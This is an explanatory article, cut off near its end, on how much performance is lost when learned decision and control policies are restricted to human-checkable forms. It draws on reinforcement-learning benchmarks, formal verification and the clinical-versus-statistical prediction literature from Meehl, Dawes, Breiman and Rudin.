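# How much capability is lost by forcing learned policies into human-checkable forms

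## What the restriction is and how its cost is measured

Many automated decisions, from approving loans to steering vehicles, now come from neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and that nobody can read as a set of reasons. Some researchers and regulators would prefer these decisions to come from rules that a person can read and check, such as a point score, a short decision tree or a few lines of code. Rules this small cannot express everything a large network can. Statisticians and psychologists have long asked how much performance is lost as a result, and engineers who design control systems are still studying the question.

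The measured loss in capability can depend heavily on how the readable policy is trained, as results from a simulated spacecraft show. In Lunar Lander, a standard test for control software, a program receives eight numbers (the craft's position, speed, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground) and sets the main and side engines. A score of 200 counts as a successful landing. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network with 68,610 adjustable numbers on this task, and it scored 298.5 on average. They also trained a decision tree with eight end points, or leaves, each holding a simple formula for the engines. This tree had 165 adjustable numbers and scored 300.5, so the restriction caused no measured loss. Another eight-leaf tree with 165 numbers scored −126.6 after being trained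 in a softer, network-like form and then converted to a readable tree.

### Prediction, control and return

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. The network and both trees are policies. Landing is a sequential control task, meaning that it has many steps and each action affects later situations. A prediction task involves estimating an outcome that the estimate does not change, such as whether a scan shows a tumour.

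Researchers usually describe sequential tasks as Markov decision processes. In the definition that Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, use, such a process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, the probability of each next state, and the probability of each starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. The return is the total reward that a policy collects over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

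J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its value. A prediction task is a special case in which the answer to one input doesn't affect which input comes next.

### The permitted forms

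A human-checkable form is simple and short enough for a person to follow, read in full or test against stated requirements. The table lists five such forms, each with an invented rule for deciding whether a hospital should keep a patient overnight.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Point score | Age over 75: 1 point. Fever: 1 point. Low blood pressure: 2 points. Keep the patient at 2 points or more. |
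| Linear rule | Keep the patient if 0.02 × age + 0.5 × (temperature − 37) + 0.04 × (120 − blood pressure) exceeds 2. |
| Decision tree | Is blood pressure below 90? If yes, keep. If no, is the patient over 75? If no, send home. If yes, is there a fever? If yes, keep; if no, send home. |
| Rule list | If blood pressure is below 90, keep. Otherwise, if the patient is over 75 with a fever, keep. Otherwise, send home. |
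| Short program | Take the last three temperature readings. If each is higher than the one before, keep. Otherwise apply the point score. |

Point scores and linear rules are both scoring rules, formulas that predict by adding up a few weighted items. The simplest kind uses unit weights, which means it puts all predictors on the same scale and weights them equally, so only the sign of each is left to choose. Flexible models, such as neural networks and large ensembles of trees, are at the other extreme and have few limits on the relationships they can fit.

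A programmatic policy is a policy written as source code, and it can be very short. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, trained one for CartPole, a task in which a cart must move left or right to keep a pole upright. The whole program is a single test that pushes the cart left if −0.16 − 0.31p − 2.1v − 6.6a − 2.3w is above zero and right otherwise. Here p and v are the cart's position and velocity, and a and w are the pole's angle and rotation speed. The program earns the maximum score of 500.

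### What "checkable" can mean

A person can work out any one decision of the CartPole program by hand, a property usually called simulatability. If the cart is still in the centre and the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right without rotating, the sum is −0.16 − 0.33 = −0.49, so the cart moves right, in the direction of the lean.

Reading a whole policy takes a different kind of effort from following one of its decisions. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measure the two separately. They use the computing time for one action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the program's length in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading it all. They first write every policy as plain code with each operation spelled out, because a call to a stored model is equally short whether the model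 is a tiny tree or a large network. A policy can score low on one measure and high on the other. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten comparisons for any one decision, but someone reading the whole tree must go through 1,023 tests. A very small network can be short to write down and still need all of its arithmetic for every action.

A machine can also do the checking through formal verification, which proves that a system meets a stated requirement. In an example from Kohler and colleagues, a solver checks whether a lander's policy would push the craft downwards in any state close to the ground. If the solver finds such a state, the craft may crash. If it proves that none exists, the policy will not take that action in any state close to the ground, including those that no test flight reached. Trees suit formal verification because each leaf covers a box-shaped region of states,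 so a program can go through the tree once, list the boxes and compute the highest and lowest output in each. Paleja and colleagues show that the work grows only in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of inputs. For neural networks the equivalent problem is NP-complete at best, so no known method avoids an explosion of work in the worst case.

A proof of this kind covers only what the policy does at a single moment, so proving that the craft lands safely also requires a model of how the craft moves. A person who can read a rule may still miss its errors, and Hu and colleagues warn that readable syntax can itself lead people to trust behaviour that nobody has validated.

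### Splitting the loss in two

The restriction loss is the performance of the best unrestricted system available minus that of the restricted one. It has two sources. The permitted form may be too small to hold a good enough policy, or it may hold one that training fails to find. Write U for the best unrestricted system available, F for the best rule of the permitted form, and R for the rule that training actually delivers:

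J(U) − J(R) = [J(U) − J(F)] + [J(F) − J(R)]

The first bracket is the representation gap. It remains even if somebody finds the best rule of the permitted form, so only a larger or richer form can close it. The second is the search gap, which better algorithms can close.

Splitting a loss exactly requires knowing F, which is unknown for most tasks. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) computes it for some small tasks by turning the search for the best tree into an optimisation problem that a solver can finish with a proof that no better tree of that size exists. In one of these tasks, Frozen Lake, a walker on slippery ice must cross a grid of 16 cells without falling into a hole. On a scale where random moves score 0 and the best possible policy scores 1.00, the best tree with at most eight leaves scored 0.96. The paper also tests distillation,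 which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. A tree of the same size trained to imitate the optimal policy scored 0.67. The distilled tree's restriction loss is therefore 0.33, of which 0.04 is representation gap and 0.29 is search gap.

| Task | Best policy of any kind | Best tree, up to 8 leaves | Imitating tree | Representation gap | Search gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
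| Frozen Lake, 16 cells | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Frozen Lake, 64 cells | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| XOR puzzle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The usual method of growing a tree one split at a time fails on the XOR puzzle, because the right action depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. Vos and Verwer saw another cause of the search gap on a larger lake of 144 cells, where the imitating tree used up leaves copying the expert's moves in a part of the lake that the tree's own walker never reached. The solver ran out of time on this lake at a score of 0.68. As is usual for tasks of realistic size, it is therefore unknown how much of the missing 0.32 comes from the tree form and how much from the search.

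Either gap can occur without the other. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, describe a slippery maze in which the optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree four levels deep. The best two-level tree takes 13.3 steps, so the representation gap is half a step, or about 4%. Kohler and colleagues (2026) built a four-cell grid in which a tree with a single test is optimal, so the representation gap is zero. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, found that tree in only 3% of runs, though it found an optimal unrestricted policy for the same grid in 50%. The two lander trees have the same form and size, so the 427-point difference between them comes entirely from search.

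The representation gap depends heavily on the size limit. Paleja and colleagues prove that their trees can approximate any continuous function if they may grow large enough, so the performance loss comes from the cap on size rather than from the tree form itself. A task also often has many good solutions. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given class whose error is close to the lowest achievable in that class, and some of its members may be far simpler than others. In control, similarly, Andriushchenko and colleagues found optimal policies that fit a two-level tree in tasks where the optimal policy from a standard solver did not fit even five levels. Failing to compress one good policy is therefore weak evidence that no simple good policy exists.

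### Why a restriction can help

Simple rules sometimes beat flexible models, which is usually explained by the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error that comes from a form too rigid to match the true pattern, no matter how much data there is. Variance is the error that arises because the learned rule changes with the sample it was trained on. For squared error, the expected error on new cases is the squared bias plus the variance plus noise that no model can remove.

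Restricting a policy to a simple rule can reduce error when data are scarce, but this advantage shrinks and then reverses as the number of cases grows. Suppose a simple rule has a squared bias of 3 and a variance of 40 divided by the number of cases, while a flexible model has no bias and a variance of 400 divided by the number of cases. With 60 cases, the error excluding noise is 3.7 for the simple rule and 6.7 for the flexible model. The two errors are equal at 120 cases. With 1,200 cases, the simple rule's error is 3.0 and the flexible model's is 0.3.

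Something similar happens in control when a policy trains on an imperfect model of the world. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a network policy that kept improving on the learned model as its hidden layer grew, but did worse in the real environment once the layer had more than about 250 units. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) found that cutting branches off a tree policy occasionally raised its return, and suggest that the removed branches had fit quirks of the training data.

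### Compared with what, and on which scale

Suppose a point score predicts hospital readmissions correctly 70% of the time, compared with 65% for experienced doctors, 70% for linear regression and 78% for the best flexible model. An author could accurately report that the score beats the doctors, that it matches the regression, or that it is eight percentage points less accurate than the best flexible model, but only the last comparison measures the restriction loss. Beating the doctors shows that the score is worth having, and matching the regression shows that rounding the weights lost little accuracy.

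Even that comparison depends on how good the flexible model is. On one version of Lunar Lander, Ringer and Tokic report a score of 233 for a tree with up to 1,024 leaves and 149 for the network it imitated, an apparent gain of 84 points from the restriction. Hu and colleagues trained a network that scored 283 on the same version, 50 points more than the tree. The two teams' test conditions may differ, but they are unlikely to differ by enough to erase that loss. A tree that imitates a weak network can also perform badly itself. In a follow-up by Vos and Verwer, *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), distilled trees failed in the tasks where the network they copied had found a bad policy.

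The scales differ too, so a loss of "two points" can't be interpreted without knowing which scale is in use. Percentage accuracy is the share of correct answers, and it depends on how common each outcome is. If 95% of patients survive, a rule that always predicts survival is 95% accurate. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold chosen for action. In Elo, the chess rating system, only differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64% against them.

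Normalised return places a policy between two anchors:

(policy's return − random policy's return) ÷ (reference policy's return − random policy's return)

The result depends on the choice of reference. A score of 1 means optimal performance in Vos and Verwer, who use the true optimum, but in the 2025 evaluation by Kohler and colleagues it means matching a trained network. No formula converts a loss on one of these scales into a loss on another, because each scale depends on facts about the task that the others leave out.

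Average scores also hide the bad episodes, which matter most for safety. In a pendulum-balancing task, Ringer and Tokic report an average of −207 for their tree, modestly worse than the network's −174, but the tree's results had twice the spread. When a task has a pass mark, the size of the loss may matter less than whether the policy still passes. In a landing task with a pass mark of 200, Hu and colleagues' network scores 283 and their learned program 260, so both pass, but a tree distilled from the network scores 164 and fails.

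There are three competing views of this loss of capability. One, which goes back to psychology in the 1950s, is that little is lost, because simple scoring rules do about as well as anything else on the noisy problems institutions face. Another is that the loss is real and grows with the amount of data, because flexible models pick up patterns that no short rule can express. The third is that there may be a loss, but it is worth accepting wherever a wrong action could do grave harm.

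## The view that little is lost: simple scoring rules since 1954

The view that simple rules lose little grew out of comparisons between formulas and experienced professionals. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, offence and previous convictions, and predicted success on parole by counting the favourable ones. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

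Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. The count's predictions of violation were right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for two of the psychiatrists. Its predictions of success were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the two psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl (1996) point out in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists also left many men unclassified, whereas the count covered everyone.

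Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 such studies in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked only whether a professional or a fixed procedure predicts better when both have the same facts about a person and must choose from a short list of possible outcomes. The procedure did at least as well in every study, once a statistical error in the single apparent exception is corrected.

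Some of the formulas matched or beat human judges while using less information. In 1943 the psychologist Ted Sarbin used a formula to predict students' college grades from two numbers, an aptitude test score and the high school record. The college's counsellors had both numbers, plus interest and personality tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

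In another early study, Wittman scored patients with schizophrenia on 30 items to predict how they would respond to electroshock therapy. Wittman weighted the items by judgement, based on the importance earlier studies had given them. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's forecasts influenced the later ratings of outcome, which would have made the staff look more accurate.

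Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) published the largest meta-analysis of this research, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. It covers 136 studies and 617 comparisons, in areas including medical diagnosis, job performance, bankruptcy and violence. They counted one method as clearly more accurate only if its advantage was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. By this standard, mechanical procedures were clearly more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were in 8, and the two were roughly even in 64. On average, the procedures were about 10% more accurate than clinicians.

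Clinicians did worse overall even though most of these studies gave them all the information the formula had and more. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had no field or profession in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference. In a second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), statistical methods did better in 52% of 48 comparisons, clinicians in 10%, and the rest were about even, according to Recht.

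### Random weights and equal weights

Most of the formulas in Meehl's review were already simple, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes asked how much simpler they could become. Standard linear regression chooses the weights that give the smallest squared error on past cases. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan replaced those weights with random ones in work published in 1974. For each task, they decided in advance whether each predictor should count for or against the outcome, put all predictors on a common scale, and drew the size of every weight at random. They built 10,000 such rules per task. They also tried equal weights and a "model of the judge", a linear formula fitted to an expert's forecasts rather than to the actual outcomes.

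The table gives the results as Dawes (1979) summarised them in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Each number is a correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for.

| Task | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best weights, same cases |
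|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from 11 personality-test scores | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades at Illinois, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
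| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in all five tasks, and random weights beat or tied the judges too. More surprisingly, equal weights did better than regression on new cases in three of the four tasks that allow the comparison. Only 5 of the 29 individual clinical psychologists in the first task did better than equal weights, and none did better than regression.

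But the evidence against regression is weaker than it looks in the table. The two rows on Illinois grades cover the same 90 students, so equal weights predicted better than regression on two data sets and worse on one. That one was by far the largest, with 861 patients, or 78 per predictor, compared with nine students per predictor in the Illinois data. There, regression explained about 21% of the variation and equal weights about 12%, so with plentiful data the simplest rule missed almost half of what a linear formula could predict.

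### Why the weights matter so little

A short derivation shows why such crude weights can work. Let every predictor be scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let y be the outcome, ŷ the best weighted sum of the predictors, and s any other weighted sum, such as the one with equal weights. The multiple correlation R is the correlation between ŷ and y.

The error y − ŷ must be uncorrelated with every predictor, because otherwise a change in that predictor's weight would reduce the error. It is therefore also uncorrelated with s, which means that s has the same covariance with y as with ŷ. Dividing by the standard deviations, and using the fact that R equals the standard deviation of ŷ divided by that of y, gives:

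corr(s, y) = R × corr(s, ŷ)

A simple sum's correlation with the outcome equals that of the best weighted sum multiplied by the correlation between the two sums. Two sums of the same predictors are usually highly correlated.

Suppose the best weights for three standardized predictors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the covariance between the best sum and the equal-weighted sum is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1. The variance of the best sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and that of the equal-weighted sum is 3. The correlation between the two sums is therefore 1 ÷ √(0.38 × 3), or about 0.94. If each pair of predictors has a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 2 and the variances are 0.69 and 6. The correlation between the sums then rises to about 0.98, because correlated predictors can partly substitute for one another.

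| Best weights | Correlation among predictors | Signs in the simple rule | Correlation between the two sums | An R of 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | all correct | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | all correct | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | all correct | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | smallest weight reversed | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | largest weight reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 |

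Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" for the pattern in the first two rows. Near the best weights, large changes in the weights cause small changes in accuracy, which is also one reason Rashomon sets can be large. The last three rows show the limits of this pattern. Equal weights lose a third of the correlation when one predictor provides most of the predictive power, and a wrong sign on an important predictor can make the rule worthless.

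The formula also gives the correlation between the two sums in Dawes's results. For the 861 patients it is 0.34 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.74, well below the values in the worked example. Overfitting can't explain the difference, because regression did equally well on old and new patients. The maximum was therefore not very flat, at least for the personality test.

In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) tried to put a general limit on the loss. Suppose k uncorrelated predictors have true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and a forecaster gives each a weight of 0.5. Wainer concludes that the expected loss is less than k/96 of the outcome's variance, but the proof adds up the squared errors across the interval without dividing by the interval's width. The correct figure is k/48, which is still modest at about 6% of the variance for three predictors.

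A bigger difficulty is that the theorem describes outcomes that are unusually easy to predict. Three uncorrelated predictors with weights in that range would explain about 81% of the variance on average. In Dawes's studies of patients and students, the best linear formulas explained between 21% and 48%.

### Why adding up is often good enough

A scoring rule also assumes that the effects of the predictors add up, so the effect of one doesn't depend on the value of another. This assumption is often false, but Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, gives three reasons why this does little harm.

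One reason simple scoring rules work well is that most predictors in these studies are related to the outcome in the same direction, whatever the values of the other predictors. An applicant with a higher test score is more likely to do well in graduate school, whether the applicant's grades are good or bad. A sum approximates any relationship of this kind fairly closely. A second reason is that random error in measuring the outcome shrinks all the best weights by the same factor, which leaves their proportions unchanged. Finally, error in measuring the predictors blurs sharp boundaries. Suppose that people succeed only if two abilities both exceed a threshold. On a graph of the two true abilities, the region of success has a square corner. On a graph of noisy test scores, the best dividing line is a curve, and it gets straighter as the noise increases.

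The ellipse task is a good test of the claim because its true formula contains only interactions. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were its size, eccentricity and greyness. A plain sum of the three still correlated 0.97 with that value, missing about 6% of the variance. But the formula had no noise, so a model that could multiply would have reached 1.00.

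Grove and Meehl found that, across their 136 studies, formulas that let one predictor change the effect of another beat simpler formulas by about two percentage points, once they set aside one very large study. They also found that weighted linear formulas gave the best results and that plain sums of raw scores did less well. Summing raw scores is a harsher simplification than Dawes's equal weights, because a predictor measured in large units dominates the sum.

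### When estimated weights do worse than equal ones

Regression has to estimate its weights, and with few cases the estimates are poor. Roughly, each weight estimated from n cases adds 1/n of the noise variance to the squared error on new cases. If R is 0.50, noise makes up 75% of the outcome's variance. With three predictors, regression estimates three weights, while the equal-weighted rule estimates only one, to turn the sum into a forecast. Estimating the two extra weights therefore adds about 2 × 0.75 ÷ n to regression's squared error, as a fraction of the outcome's variance.

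In the worked example above, equal weights lose a fixed 3.1% of the variance if the predictors are uncorrelated and 0.85% if they correlate at 0.5. Regression needs about 49 cases (16 per predictor) to match equal weights when the predictors are uncorrelated, and about 177 cases (59 per predictor) when they are correlated.

The figure of 16 cases per predictor agrees with simulations from the early 1970s, which Dawes draws on to say that regression needs 15 to 20. Einhorn and Hogarth analysed the problem mathematically in 1975. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton's summary in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), they found that equal weights do well when the predictors explain no more than half of the variance, when there are ten or fewer cases per predictor, and when the predictors are correlated.

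Wainer went further and argued that unequal weights are rarely worth using, even when the true weights are known. Einhorn and Hogarth disagreed, and did not support equal weights when the sample is large enough to show that the true weights differ. The result for the 861 patients supports their view.

Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, was even more sceptical of equal weights. Newman generated artificial data with known weights, fitted several models to one sample and tested them on another. Equal weights won only when all the true weights were positive and fairly similar and the sample had fewer than about 50 cases. Ridge regression, which stabilises the estimated weights by pulling them towards zero, always beat ordinary regression. Similarly, a complex model with suitably restrained estimates can avoid much of the accuracy loss caused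 by small samples while still fitting more detailed patterns.

Unlike Newman's artificial world, the real world changes. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes an estimate by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal that an investor with a portfolio of 50 assets would need about 500 years of data before the theoretically optimal weights reliably beat equal shares. Nobody has that much data, and the economy of 500 years ago would be a poor guide to today's.

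### Rules that use one reason

Equal weighting discards the weights but still uses every predictor. In 1996 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested a rule that usually discards most of the predictors too. They called it take-the-best, and it chooses which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It works from a list of yes-or-no cues, for example whether a city has a football team in the top league:

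1. Rank the cues by how often each one picks the right answer when it distinguishes between the two options.
2. Go down the list until a cue is positive for one option and negative for the other.
3. Choose the option with the positive cue, and ignore the rest of the list.

If a weighted sum has weights of 4, 2 and 1, the later cues together can never outweigh an earlier one, so the sum and take-the-best always agree. When the weights are more even, take-the-best discards information. Gigerenzer and his colleagues expected it to be slightly less accurate than regression on the city problem, but it was more accurate.

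Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) repeated the contest on 20 data sets, including school dropout rates and other problems from biology, sociology and economics. They also corrected a flaw in earlier research, which had tested regression but not equal weights on new cases. Regression fitted the known cases best, but on new cases take-the-best was the most accurate on average, followed by equal weights and then regression. Take-the-best looked up only 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two used 7.7. Experts in decision theory who guessed the result in advance expected take-the-best to lose by 5 to 10 percentage points.

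These results show that ignoring information can improve predictions, but not how the rules compare with the best available model, because the strongest alternative in the contest was linear regression. Ordinary regression is a weak benchmark on small data sets, as Newman's results with ridge regression suggest. Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best against a neural network in 2003, but only on the city problem.

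In a bankruptcy study that Dawes discusses, a single financial ratio did about as well as linear formulas. Forty-three loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would fail within three years, and on average they classified 74% correctly. Linear formulas classified about 78% correctly, and the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities classified 80% correctly. The formulas and the ratio differed by only about one firm in 60, so the formulas seem to have added nothing to the ratio.

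Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe a well-known medical decision tree by Breiman and colleagues that sorts heart attack patients into high and low risk with at most three questions. A patient whose systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91 is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years old is at low risk, and an older patient is at high risk only if the heart is beating abnormally fast. The tree was more accurate than some far more complex statistical methods. Todd and Gigerenzer add that building such a tree can take a lot of computation, even though a doctor can use it in seconds. In the terms of the previous section, the representation gap may be small even though the right tree is hard to find.

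### Whether simplicity explains the wins

Clinicians are inconsistent, which may explain most of their losses to formulas. The best evidence is the "model of the judge", a formula fitted only to an expert's forecasts, without any outcome data. It usually predicts outcomes better than the expert does, and did so for all 80 of the Illinois student judges and 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists. Dawes first argued that the formula captured the expert's sound principles and left out the effects of fatigue, boredom and headaches. In 1972 Dawes withdrew the first half of that explanation ("I was wrong"), because formulas with random weights did about as well. The expert's weights therefore contributed little beyond the right signs, and the formula's remaining advantage was that it treated identical cases the same way.

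A large neural network can also follow a fixed procedure. The fact that simple scoring rules outperformed clinicians is therefore evidence for using some fixed procedure, whether or not anyone can read it.

Recht's analysis also supports this view. If we judge forecasts by their average score, the best forecast for people with identical records depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them. For example, if 30% of the men with a certain record violate parole, and the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the best forecast for each of those men is 30%. A professional can't beat a table of the correct rates without information missing from the records.

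The ideal rule in this argument is far from simple, however, because it is a table with an entry for every possible record. Burgess's 21 facts, if each is either favourable or not, allow about 2.1 million records, and he had only 3,000 men. Counting the favourable facts reduces the table to 22 entries, with an average of about 136 men in each, although the highest and lowest counts had far fewer. The simple rule was a sensible response to a shortage of data.

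The formulas also depended on human expertise that the contests did not measure. People had chosen the predictors, measured them and decided whether each one raised or lowered the score. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and rated overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, but a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did predict it. Dawes concluded that good prediction depends on choosing the right variables and then adding them up, and the contests show that people are bad at the adding. When nobody has chosen the variables, as with the raw pixels of a medical scan, a formula has no signed predictors to add up.

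Better forecasts don't always lead to better decisions, an objection that *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) raises to requiring doctors to follow guidelines. Most of the research compares yes-or-no forecasts of illness, which reveal little about how well doctors judge probabilities. But the choice of treatment depends on those probabilities and on what each outcome would mean for the patient. The comparisons also leave out anything nobody recorded. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula. Clinicians in the 136 studies often had information the formulas lacked and still seldom beat them, so probably either useful exceptions of this kind are rare or clinicians think they see them more often than they occur.

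Despite all of these objections, a fixed rule still predicts at least as well as a professional on average when the possible outcomes are few and the relevant facts are already coded. In those conditions, an institution that replaces unaided judgement with a readable score will rarely lose accuracy. Equal weights with the correct signs also predict almost as well as regression weights, and sometimes better, when there are a handful of well-chosen predictors and a few dozen cases.

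This evidence does not show that little is lost compared with the best possible model. Measuring the restriction loss requires a strong unrestricted model, and neither Meehl nor Dawes had one. Dawes gave a partial answer when a university dean complained that the admissions formula correlated only 0.4 with later success and the committee's judgement 0.2, and that "twice nothing is nothing". He replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone should assume that the other 84% was predictable. Much of it may be luck, but a linear formula's errors don't show how much is luck and how much is a pattern the formula can't express. Finding out requires a more flexible model and enough cases to train it.

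## The view that the loss is real and grows with data

By the end of the 1990s, statisticians had the flexible models that Meehl and Dawes lacked. Leo Breiman used them in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) to argue that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He had spent 13 years as a consultant on problems such as forecasting smog, and he complained that most statisticians assumed a simple formula and drew conclusions from its weights without checking how well it predicted.

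Breiman graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. A random forest combines the votes of perhaps 100 trees, each grown on a slightly different version of the data and with a random choice of predictors at each split. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow how that many trees together produce a prediction.

| Data set | Cases to learn from | Single tree, % wrong | Forest, % wrong |
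|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | about 690 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Breast cancer | about 630 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 7,291 | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 15,000 | 12.4 | 3.4 |

The forest was barely better than the tree on the diabetes data, where even the better model was wrong about a quarter of the time. It made 64% fewer errors than the tree on digits and 73% fewer on letters. Both of those datasets had many more examples, and the right answer in them is rarely in doubt.

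Breiman also denied that a readable model is the best route to understanding. In one data set, 32 of 155 hepatitis patients died, so predicting that everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a linear rule for yes-or-no outcomes, was wrong 17.4% of the time and a random forest 12.3%. The regression's weights suggested that two facts about the patients mattered most, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting that everyone survives. The forest ranked two different facts highest, and a forest given either one alone was wrong 14.3% of the time.

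That last figure also counts against Breiman's argument. A forest with one input is a curve relating one number to the risk of death, and a doctor could read the risk off a graph. This forest closes about three points of the five-percentage-point gap between the regression and the full forest, although Breiman chose the input after seeing the data on all the patients, which makes the result look slightly better than it should.

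### The reply from credit scoring

Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac published a reply alongside Breiman's article. The company's scorecards started from records such as a customer's last 12 monthly bills and payments. Its staff turned these into quantities a client could understand, such as how often the customer had recently been more than two months behind. They then divided each quantity into ranges and assigned points to each range.

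Hoadley built an unusually large scorecard, the "Fat Scorecard", with 27 quantities and 162 weights. It slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, and adjusting for interactions between the quantities did not improve it. It also beat a smaller, more traditional scorecard on four test samples, the last taken three years later. Hoadley gave no error rates, worked for the company that sold the scorecards, and did not claim the result would hold everywhere. The win over the smaller scorecard also suggests that a tighter size limit would have reduced accuracy somewhat.

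Breiman answered that Fair Isaac was an exception and that interpretability is "a secondary goal that can be finessed". His example was a money manager who picked stocks with large neural networks but showed clients small, readable trees fitted to the networks' output.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who develops interpretable models, sides with Hoadley. Rudin points out that Breiman's simple models were linear formulas and trees grown one split at a time. Growing a tree this way can miss a good small tree, so Breiman's table mixes the search gap with the representation gap. Rudin also counts generalised additive models, which add up one curve per predictor, as simple. Such a model can let the risk of reoffending fall with age and then level off, which a linear formula can't do.

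Rudin also argues that noisy outcomes enlarge the Rashomon set, which makes it likely that some models in it are simple. Rudin's team saw this when it tried to predict manhole fires in New York from records going back to the 1880s. No complex method beat logistic regression, and engineers who could read the regression helped correct the data.

Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate computer vision and language, where the input almost completely determines the answer. The remaining disagreement with Breiman is therefore about noisy problems, where the amount of data matters. Rudin argues that noise makes complex models generalise badly, which leads analysts to choose simpler ones. This effect should weaken as the number of cases grows.

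### Where the error curves cross

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat requiring a model to be readable as restricting the choice to a smaller set of models. They split a model's error into approximation error and estimation error, which correspond roughly to bias and variance. More data reduces only the estimation error.

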